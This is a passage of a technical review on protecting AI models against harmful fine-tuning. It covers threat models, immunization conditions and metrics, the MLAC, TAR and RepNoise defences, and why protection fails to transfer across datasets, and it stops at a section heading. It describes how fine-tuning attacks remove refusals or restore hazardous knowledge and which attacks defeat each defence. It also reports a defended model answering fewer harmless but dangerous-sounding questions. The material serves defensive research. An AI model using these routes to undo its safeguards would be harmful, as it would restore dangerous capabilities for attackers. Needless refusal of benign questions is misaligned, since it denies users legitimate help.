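# Safeguards against fine-tuning toward a family of harmful tasks: worst-case and distributionally robust methods

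## Harmful fine-tuning and what a safeguard must do

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a released or hosted AI model comply with harmful requests or gain a harmful capability. Developers train most chat models to decline dangerous requests, but anyone who can fine-tune a model can undo this training, sometimes with only a few examples. Since the early 2020s, researchers have looked for ways to change a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning is slow or fails, while benign fine-tuning still works. This is called immunization.

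An immunization method needs examples of the harm, and most methods take them from a single dataset. A real attacker may use different data or pursue a different harm. Here, a harmful task is a harmful behaviour or capability together with the data that trains it, and a task family is the set of harmful tasks the attacker may choose from. The defender has seen at most a few tasks in the family and must also protect the model against the rest.

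### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning takes a trained model and continues training it on a new, usually much smaller dataset. At each step, it compares the model's outputs with the desired answers, computes a loss (a number that grows with the mismatch) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which takes a lot of computation when there are billions of them.

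Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to save that cost. It leaves an original weight matrix $W$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, untouched and learns a correction $\Delta$ to add to it. The correction must be a product of two thin matrices:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times r},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d},\; r \ll \min(n,d).$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Attackers benefit from this reduction too. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) started with copies of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, after an erasure method had removed an artist's style from them. Fine-tuning these copies with LoRA on 20 images brought the style back within a few passes over the images.

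### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and an attacker controls everything that happens after the download. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who picks the harmful data and the whole training procedure, and who may change the weights before training starts. The defender knows none of these choices in advance. The attacker does have limited money, and in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) assume a budget that is enough for fine-tuning but too small to train a language model from scratch.

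Nobody supervises the attacker's training, so a defence has to be in the weights already. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on open-weight language models, therefore concentrates on such defences. Methods that adjust the fine-tuning itself, or repair the model afterwards, need a provider who runs the training. The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

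In the hosted setting, the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the developer picks the algorithm and its settings and may inspect the upload. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) describes the upload as a mixture in which a share $p$ of the examples is harmful and the other $1-p$ comes from an ordinary task. The customer may have planted the harmful examples or simply failed to clean the data.

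In one experiment in the survey, researchers gave safety training to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and then fine-tuned it to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The 1,000 fine-tuning examples included a varying share of harmful ones. As that share rose, the model gave harmful answers more often, but its accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, so a provider who checks only the customer's task would notice nothing. Filtering the upload helps, but a moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested let through 7.71 percent of the harmful examples and rejected 3.64 percent of the harmless ones.

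At least one large provider is withdrawing from offering fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had not used it before, and its *Deprecations* list says that remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Open weights are also harder to defend than a fine-tuning service, and a defence that works for open weights should work for a service too.

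### Safeguards on behaviour and safeguards on capability

Refusal is a safeguard on behaviour. In the Llama-2-7B experiment, for example, the researchers trained the model before the attack on 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers, until it reliably gave safe answers. Such training changes how the model tends to answer but largely leaves what it already knew about the subject in the weights, so harmful fine-tuning only has to change that tendency back.

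A capability safeguard aims to produce a model that could not help with a harmful task even if it complied. The simplest way is to keep the relevant material out of the original training data. For the Deep Ignorance models, O'Brien and colleagues trained one 6.9-billion-parameter language model on data from which a strong filter had removed hazardous material, and an unfiltered counterpart for comparison. An attacker who fine-tunes the filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that harmless data can also support a harmful task, so a model that never saw the dangerous documents may still be well prepared to learn from them. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, has the same aim and a poor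 record against later fine-tuning.

An attack that removes refusal can be quick, whereas one that adds capability is closer to ordinary model development. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published by OpenAI in August 2025, describes the company's attempt to add dangerous capability to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the model in biology, with access to web browsing, and in computer-security contests. On tests of dangerous capability, the result still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. That outcome reflects the limits of the starting model and the training, and provides little evidence about how well any safeguard works.

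### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions that a defence should meet. They start from a description of the attack. Write $M_{\theta[t]}$ for the model after $t$ training steps and $D_{\text{harmful}}$ for the harmful data, which consist of prompts $X$ and target responses $Y$. The attacker looks for the parameters that minimize the expected loss,

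$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta[t]} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X), Y\big),$$

and can afford at most $T$ steps. An asterisk, as in $M^*$, marks the immunized model.

Resistance is the condition that the attack fails or costs too much. Let $f$ be a measure of harmfulness, for instance the output of a toxicity classifier, and let $\phi$ be the highest value that the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires

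$$f\big(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance allows the model to cross the threshold eventually, and the defender tries to make the number of steps before the crossing as large as possible. It is enough in practice if that number exceeds $T$. Both versions presuppose a model that is acceptably safe at release.

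The stability condition protects the ordinary user. With $g$ as a measure of general ability and $D_{\text{ref}}$ as a set of reference tests, it reads

$$g\big(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}\big) \approx g\big(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Without it, a defender could achieve perfect resistance by ruining the model. The paper adds that immunization should not make the model less safe in other ways, such as by making it easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

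Trainability asks that benign fine-tuning still work at about the old speed. For a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$, and with $g$ now read as a loss, the condition is

$$\min_\theta g\big(M^*_{\theta[t_1]}, D_{\text{ok}}\big) \approx \min_\theta g\big(M_{\theta[t_2]}, D_{\text{ok}}\big), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon.$$

The paper treats this condition as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But it warns that such a defence would give people with harmless purposes a reason to break it and share the result.

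Finally, a defence should generalize. If it uses only a subset $D_{\text{harm}}$ of the harmful data, it should still resist an attack that uses a disjoint subset $D'_{\text{harm}}$. When both subsets come from the same domain, such as toxic text, the paper calls this in-domain generalization. If the defender used toxic text and the attacker uses answers to harmful questions, the defence needs cross-domain generalization. The paper leaves open how much cross-domain generalization one can realistically expect.

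Generalization is the condition that is hard to meet for a task family. A defender can test the other three before release by running reference tests, fine-tuning on benign data it chooses, and attacking the model with the harmful data it has. Generalization is harder to test because the defender does not have the attacker's dataset, which may not exist yet. Resistance on average is of little use, since the attacker needs only one dataset $D'$ in the family for which $f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D')$ rises above $\phi$ within the budget.

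Generalization is easier for the attacker. Huang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the loss on harmful examples outside the training set as well as on those in it. A modest set of harmful examples therefore teaches the model a general willingness to comply, and a defence has to be equally broad. Yet the survey lists only resistance and stability as goals for a defence. It includes generalization as a rule for fair testing, which requires the defender's harmful examples to differ from the attacker's.

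### Four degrees of departure from the defender's data

"Different data" can mean several things, and a defence may cope with one and fail on another. It helps to fix four degrees.

The attacker may use new samples from the same dataset as the defender, so that the two sets of examples look much alike. Zheng and Yeh tested their defence this way, using 20 generated images of a style to immunize the model and 20 others from the same generator to attack it. The protocol in the survey by Huang and colleagues requires little more, since one harmful dataset can supply the defence, the attack and the test prompts as long as no example is used twice. RepNoise and TAR, two defences that train against a simulated attacker, also assume that the defender has harmful data similar to the attacker's.

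*Another dataset for the same harm.* The attacker wants to train the model for the same harm the defender anticipated, but has collected the examples independently. For an image generator, these could be other pictures by the same painter or other captions for them; for a language model, they could be other questions and answers on the same forbidden subject. This is a concern because, as Li and colleagues note, a defender wants to block a concept but can train on only a finite sample of it. The two samples may differ in low-level features unrelated to the harm, and the defence may depend on those features.

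An attacker may pursue a harmful behaviour or capability that the defender's data do not contain. A mild test is to leave one BeaverTails category, such as animal abuse, out of the defence data and then attack with that category. A harder test is to defend against toxic text and attack with harmful question answering.

Fine-tuning on data that look benign can also make a model less safe. In the mixture of Huang and colleagues, this includes the case $p = 0$, where none of the uploaded data is harmful. Hossain and colleagues call it accidental tampering when a developer adapts a model for an honest purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. An attacker can also deliberately write examples that pass a provider's moderation but still teach harmful behaviour.

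Under the formal definition, new samples and another dataset both count as in-domain generalization, and another harm counts as cross-domain generalization. Benign-looking data can fall outside the definition because both of its subsets are drawn from the harmful data. The four degrees also describe only differences in data. An attacker with open weights can also use a training procedure the defender did not assume, for example one with a different learning rate (the size of each training step), or rewrite the weights before training.

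### Measures of protection

The *harmful score* is the percentage of a model's answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags as harmful. Some studies instead ask a language model to grade each answer on a five-point scale, or search the answers for set phrases, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. The moderation model also flags some harmless answers. At the false-alarm rate of 3.64 percent that Huang and colleagues report, a model that gave no harmful answers would still score between 3 and 4.

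A model can also score high while giving answers that are useless to an attacker. Some attacks damage the model so badly that it complies with every request but can no longer do much. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack in their main results only if the model loses no more than 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

For capabilities the more common measure is the *similarity gap ratio* (SGR), the percentage by which immunization lowers the harmful performance that an attacker reaches. Zheng and Yeh introduced it for image generators, where performance means the similarity between generated images and reference images of the forbidden style. Li and colleagues give the general form. Let $U(M)$ be the harmful-task performance that an attacker reaches by fine-tuning model $M$. Then

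$$\text{SGR} = \frac{U(M_{\text{original}}) - U(M_{\text{immunized}})}{U(M_{\text{original}})} \times 100.$$

Suppose an attack brings the original model to 80 percent accuracy on a harmful task and the immunized model to 60 percent. The SGR is $(80-60)/80 \times 100 = 25$. If the immunized model also reaches 80 percent, the SGR is zero and the defence has had no effect. If it reaches 84 percent, the SGR is −5 and immunization has made the attack more effective.

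Safeguards considered successful have SGRs well below 100. When Li and colleagues tested two immunization methods on five artists' styles, with an attacker who behaved as the original studies had assumed, the average SGR was between about 18 and 40. The ratio is also purely relative. In the example above, an SGR of 25 leaves the attacker with a model that is right 60 percent of the time, and whether that is acceptable depends on the task.

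Finally, *recovery time* is the number of training steps that an attacker needs to reach a chosen level of harmful performance. Rosati and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, define it through the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the attack data. For a released model with parameters $\theta$, an attack procedure $\mathcal{A}$ and a threshold $\epsilon$,

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \inf\{\, t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\},$$

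that is, the first step at which the expected loss is low enough, or infinity if this never happens. The expectation averages over the randomness of the attack. With the threshold set in terms of harmfulness, strong resistance amounts to an infinite recovery time and weak resistance to one longer than the attacker's budget.

The definition includes the procedure $\mathcal{A}$ because the recovery time depends heavily on it. Rosati and colleagues attacked the Deep Ignorance models by training them on questions about hazardous biology and counted the steps to 60 percent accuracy on those questions. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 steps over three runs and the filtered one took 150, which looks like a modest benefit of filtering. They then rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs, and the same attack took 225 steps. A comparable rescaling reduced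 the filtered model's count to 125. They therefore use the shortest recovery time over a specified set of procedures for a guarantee that covers more than one attack.

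## Training a model against a simulated attacker

Many immunization methods train the model before release against a simulated attacker, a procedure that stands in for a real attack by fine-tuning on harmful data. In the inner loop of training, the simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model. In the outer loop, the defender measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. The defender then discards the copy and repeats the process with a new copy of the adjusted model, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

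The scheme comes from meta-learning, which uses the same two loops to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. A defender instead looks for starting weights that make the model learn a harmful task slowly or not at all, and adds a second goal to the outer loop to keep the model useful. The best-known methods date from 2022 to 2024. Their developers reported encouraging results, but later independent tests only partly support them.

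### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, applied the two loops to a small language model. They wanted an attacker to gain nothing from having the released model, so they compared it with a model of the same design whose weights are random and which has therefore learned nothing. Let $D_n$ be a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can afford to try, and $\mathcal{M}$ the performance that a procedure reaches. The advantage of starting from the released weights $\theta$ instead of random weights $\theta^r$ is

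$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big).$$

An ideal self-destructing model has an advantage of zero or less. The formula assumes the attacker uses the best procedure in $\mathcal{F}$, but it covers only one harmful task.

The training algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), puts a small output layer for the harmful task on top of a copy of the model. The simulated attacker trains both for $K$ steps. After each step $k$, the algorithm computes the loss $\ell^h_k$ on harmful examples, and it also computes the loss $\ell^d$ of the original model on a desired task. The outer loop then changes the original weights:

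$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell^d - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \ell^h_k \Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This lowers the loss on the desired task and raises the average loss of the attacker. Meanwhile the algorithm strengthens the attacker, because it adjusts the output layer's starting weights and the attack's learning rate to bring the harmful loss down again.

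On a task with only two possible answers, the model could reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker could then recover the right answers just by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore fits a simple correction to the attacked model's outputs before measuring the loss, so that reversed answers no longer count as a successful defence.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labeled with the subject's profession and gender. The harmful task was identifying gender, and the desired task was identifying profession. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, an attacker who tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings identified gender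 about as well with the resulting model as with a model with random weights, regardless of the number of examples. The MLAC-trained model could still learn to classify professions.

MLAC's defense worked because its inner loop simulates the attacker's fine-tuning. An older method that trains the model to hide gender information without simulating fine-tuning had no visible effect on the attack. With MLAC, simulating 16 steps was enough to keep the attacker's performance close to the random model's, although the real attack ran for up to 1,000 steps.

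In this experiment, the attacker used new samples from the same collection the defender had drawn on. Henderson and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful task and has data for it. They left transfer to new but related datasets to future work, and also left open whether a blocked model could still learn desired tasks other than the one it had practised.

### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to a much larger model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly to restrict the model's knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, one field at a time. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent.

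TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that does not have to withstand fine-tuning. For the knowledge tasks, this is a form of unlearning called Random Mapping. Each layer of the model represents a token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, its activations. Random Mapping trains the model to give tokens in hazardous text fixed random activations while predicting ordinary text as before. Random Mapping alone lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6 percent on average.

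TAR then simulates attacks, sampling in each outer step from a fixed set of attackers, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The biosecurity set had six attackers, one for each combination of three data choices and two learning rates. The data were biology passages from the Pile (a large public text collection), a separate biology dataset, or harmless text followed by the Pile passages. Every attacker updated all the model's parameters for 64 steps. Running many separate attacks per outer step would take too much compute, so TAR takes points along a single attack, for instance every fourth step, and treats each as the end of a shorter attack.

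The *tamper-resistance loss* scores the attacked copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on. MLAC had reversed the attacker's loss, the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this did not work well for a large language model. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps but was low in later ones, so the attack soon recovered. Averaging the loss over steps can hide this, because a very high loss at the start offsets a low one at the end.

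TAR therefore maximizes the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. For Llama-3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this maximum is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of its training.

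A *retain loss* protects general ability. It compares the current model, before any attack, with the model $\theta_{G_0}$ that came out of the first stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \big\|_2^2 \Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is a set of harmless texts, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations on text $x$. The model must keep predicting harmless text well, and its activations on that text must not change much.

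The outer loop combines the two losses in one update. In principle, it needs to know how a small change to the original weights would alter the result of the whole attack, which means differentiating through all 64 steps. TAR uses a shortcut from meta-learning: it assumes that the attack would add the same change to the weights wherever it started. It can then compute the gradient $g_{\text{TR}}$ of the tamper-resistance loss at the attacked copy's weights and apply it directly to the original ones, together with the gradient $g_{\text{retain}}$ of the retain loss:

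$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta \big( \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}} \big).$$

The weights $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set the balance between resistance and general ability. After 750 such updates, the defender releases the model.

Taken together, the updates aim to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); \mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}),$$

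where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is the held-out hazardous text. The first term is an expectation, that is, an average over the sampled attackers, and not a maximum. Suppose that five of six attacks leave the model guessing at 25 percent on the hazardous questions and the sixth restores it to 70 percent. The average is 32.5 percent, which looks like a good defence, but a real attacker only needs the sixth attack. A worst-case objective would score the same model at 70.

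### TAR's results and its dependence on the sampled attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model with 26 different adversaries and the chemical and cybersecurity models with 24 each. The adversaries differed in their data, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), learning rate and schedule, batch size, and use of full fine-tuning or LoRA. Attacks ran for 500 steps by default. The table gives average accuracy in percent. LLMU was the most resistant of the four other unlearning methods in the main comparison. General ability is measured by accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, excluding subjects close to the restricted field.

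| Field | Hazardous questions, no defence | LLMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General ability, no defence | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After attacks, TAR models stayed much closer to chance accuracy on the hazardous questions than models trained with the other unlearning methods, but they lost an average of 10.6 percentage points in general ability. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 reduced both this loss and the protection. The biosecurity model kept a general score of 62.5 percent, but attackers reached 39.9 percent on the hazardous questions. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to Llama-3, but that version scored only 49.1 percent on general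 ability, and attacks brought its biosecurity accuracy to 50.6 percent.

The first stage, Random Mapping, makes the model safe at release, and the simulated attacks account for almost all of its resistance to attack. When TAR was run without Random Mapping, the model's accuracy on hazardous questions after attack was nearly the same, at 35.5 percent, but its accuracy before any attack was 47.3 percent.

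Ordinary fine-tuning still worked in the one field that Tamirisa and colleagues tested. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its score on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. But when an attack that fine-tunes on hazardous data fails, the model's general ability also drops, so a user with harmless aims whose data include some restricted material could end up with a poor model.

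Twenty of the 26 biosecurity attacks used the same Pile passages as some of the simulated attackers and differed only in the training procedure. Two used harmless text, two combined harmless text with the Pile passages, and only two used a hazardous biology dataset that TAR had not seen. The other two fields had no such test because the researchers could not find a held-out dataset of similar quality. No knowledge attack pursued a different harm. The averages in the table therefore show mainly how TAR copes with new training procedures, and much less how it copes with new data for the same harm.

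Even against attacks on known data, TAR's robustness depended on which attackers it had sampled in training. Early versions of the defence failed when the attacker trained on harmless text in one phase and hazardous text in another. Tamirisa and colleagues added an attacker of this kind to $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, which reduced the biosecurity accuracy after such attacks from 58.7 to 29.7 percent and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 percent.

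They take this as evidence that a defender can patch particular weaknesses. But a defender can only patch a weakness that someone has already found, and the comparison also shows how badly TAR may do against an attack that nobody thought to include. The final version still had such gaps, as its resistance varied against LoRA, which none of the simulated attackers used, and against some learning rates outside the range sampled in training.

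Resistance also depends on the length of the attack. In the preprint's abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. They later discovered that a default setting in their software had made the test attacks go through the data in orders the simulated attackers had already used. With new orders, the defence held steadily for about 500 steps and became unpredictable by 1,000. In the peer-reviewed version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

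TAR can also protect refusal. The simulated attackers trained on harmful answers from a dialogue dataset published by Anthropic, and the tamper-resistance loss rewarded a model that still preferred refusals afterwards. The five test attacks used a different dataset of 541 harmful exchanges, so each tested the defence on new data for a similar harm. The improvement was small: after the fine-tuning attacks, adversarial prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against TAR and 72.5 percent against the original Llama-3 model. Before any fine-tuning attack, they succeeded more often against TAR, at 31.4 percent compared with 14.7 percent for the original model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The weaker result may be due to the change of dataset or to the difference between refusal and knowledge, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

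### Representation Noising

Simulating attacks takes a lot of compute, and the defence may overfit to the simulated attackers. RepNoise, the method introduced in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), uses harmful data as a stand-in for the attacker's but does not simulate the fine-tuning. It changes how the model represents harmful text internally. The aim is to leave little information that any later attack could use.

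The reasoning starts from a rule of information theory. Write $X$ for the input text, $Z$ for the activations it produces and $Y$ for the output. The model computes $Y$ from $Z$, so the output cannot contain more information about the input than the activations do:

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If harmful text produced activations that were pure noise, the later layers would have nothing to work with. Rosati and colleagues also argue, from a mathematical model of training as a path between two sets of weights, that such a model is unlikely to reach harmful weights. Their derivation leaves out several terms that describe chance and the shape of the path, so it motivates the method but does not guarantee resistance.

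The RepNoise loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The stability term is the model's ordinary loss on harmless answers, and training keeps it low. The noise term measures the distance between random noise and the model's activations on harmful text, at every layer. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training raises it. The data consist of harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. RepNoise skips the words that both versions share, so it does not turn the question itself into noise.

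Rosati and colleagues applied this to the chat version of Llama-2-7B with 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. They then attacked the model with up to 10,000 harmful examples and used a classifier to score its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. In the strongest attack, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, while the defended model's reached only 0.12. A version without the noise term reached 0.77, so raising the loss on harmful answers alone was not enough. The defence used the same examples as the attack, which is the best case for a defender.

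The model's general ability barely changed. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and it learned five harmless writing tasks as well as before. But it became more cautious, and on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it fully answered 71 percent, down from 88 percent.

RepNoise's effect depends on changing the early layers. When the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence, a later attack brought the score to 0.73, the same as with no defence. Whether RepNoise works by removing information is less certain. In an early version with a heavier ascent term, a simple classifier reading the activations was less accurate at telling harmful from harmless text. In the version behind the main results, its accuracy dropped by only 0.003, which could be due to chance. The activations may have lost other information that an attacker needs, but this test does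 not show that.

RepNoise was also fragile. Raising the learning rate above those used in the main tests brought the score back to 0.74. The outcome also varied with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices made during training. With one seed, the defended model withstood three passes over the attack data at the highest learning rate of the main tests, but with another it failed after a single pass. The main results all come from one seed, which the researchers say they did not select for its results.

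RepNoise gave some protection against one kind of benign-looking data but not another. Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples of an absolutely obedient assistant raised the undefended model's harmfulness from 1.02 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and the defended model's from 1.03 to 3.4. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a large dataset of ordinary instructions, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one (2.13 against 1.68). Rosati and colleagues nevertheless describe RepNoise as a defence against both kinds of data.

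### RepNoise on unseen harms and other datasets

To test generalization, Rosati and colleagues left five categories of harm out of the defence (crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit content) and then attacked with 1,000 examples from those categories. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model scored between 0.74 and 0.80, depending on the category, while the defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14. RepNoise did equally well when they split BeaverTails at random, with half for the defender and half for the attacker.

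All these examples still came from BeaverTails, so Rosati and colleagues also used toxic texts for the model to continue, drawn from the DecodingTrust benchmark, and ran tests in which the defence and the attack used different datasets. The scores after the attack, at three learning rates, are below. Those for the toxic texts are toxicity ratings from Perspective, an automatic moderation tool.

| Defence data | Attack data | Low | Medium | High |
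|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic texts | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic texts | Toxic texts | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic texts | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic texts | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

When the attacker fine-tunes on toxic texts at the high learning rate, a defence built on toxic texts has an SGR of about 90, while one built on BeaverTails has an SGR of about 4. At the low learning rate, the BeaverTails defence has an SGR of −57.5, so it made the attack considerably more effective. The defence built on toxic texts stopped the weakest BeaverTails attack but lost most of that protection at the high learning rate.

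The defence also failed when the attack stayed with harmful questions and only their source changed, a smaller difference than that between continuing an insult and answering a question about crime. Rosati and colleagues took the model they had defended with BeaverTails and fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, either from BeaverTails or from HEx-PHI. HEx-PHI is a collection of 330 harmful questions, with slightly different formatting and a few categories, such as malware, that BeaverTails lacks. The score was 0.06 with the BeaverTails examples and 0.74 with those from HEx-PHI, which is about as high as for a successfully attacked model with no defence.

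The researchers then continued the defence with the other 230 questions from HEx-PHI and repeated the attack, which now reached only 0.01. RepNoise could block the new dataset only after the defender had obtained examples from it.

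## Why protection against one dataset may not cover others

RepNoise's failure on HEx-PHI may be partly specific to that method. But several causes of failed transfer also appear in models that have not been immunized, such as ordinary chat models and models that have only gone through unlearning, and researchers can study each cause separately in those models.

### The defence may fit the wording of its data

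The defence may depend on the length, format or sentence pattern of the examples in the defender's dataset, not just their subject. If every harmful answer in the dataset is a numbered list, a defence that reacts to numbered lists does as well in training as one that reacts to the harm.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, separated the effects of subject and wording in an unlearning experiment. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then tried to bring back the ten full names by fine-tuning on one of two datasets. The first contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, so it included names the model had unlearned. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in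 nearly the same words as the unlearned questions.

To compare the wording of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, the researchers used

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $|s|$ is the length of a sentence and $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one sentence into the other. Identical sentences score 1. The average similarity to the unlearned questions was 0.45 for the dataset about different authors and 0.23 for the one about the same authors.

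With all three unlearning methods in the experiment, training on the similarly worded dataset brought back more names. One method was gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the text it should forget. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, long training on the same authors restored no names, but a few updates on the similarly worded questions restored some. The unlearning had apparently suppressed a type of sentence more than the facts about ten people. Yoon and colleagues largely prevented the recovery by paraphrasing the questions into many different forms before the unlearning. Paraphrasing changes the wording but not the facts, so this is good evidence that the similar wording caused the recovery.

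Earlier work had pointed to subject matter instead. In tests for *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, fine-tuning restored more knowledge when the new data overlapped more with the unlearned text. Yoon and colleagues repeated these tests and noticed that the datasets differed in size, so the model had trained for longer on some than on others. When they trained for the same number of steps on each dataset and compared the highest recovery during training, most of the difference disappeared. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, fine-tuning on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter.

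All of this concerns unlearning, so applying it to immunization is an inference. An immunized model should resist training on text similar to the defender's. If that resistance depends on how the text is worded, it may not hold against an attacker who words the same harm differently. That would explain why RepNoise failed on HEx-PHI and why adding 230 examples from HEx-PHI fixed the failure.

### The defence may cover only some directions

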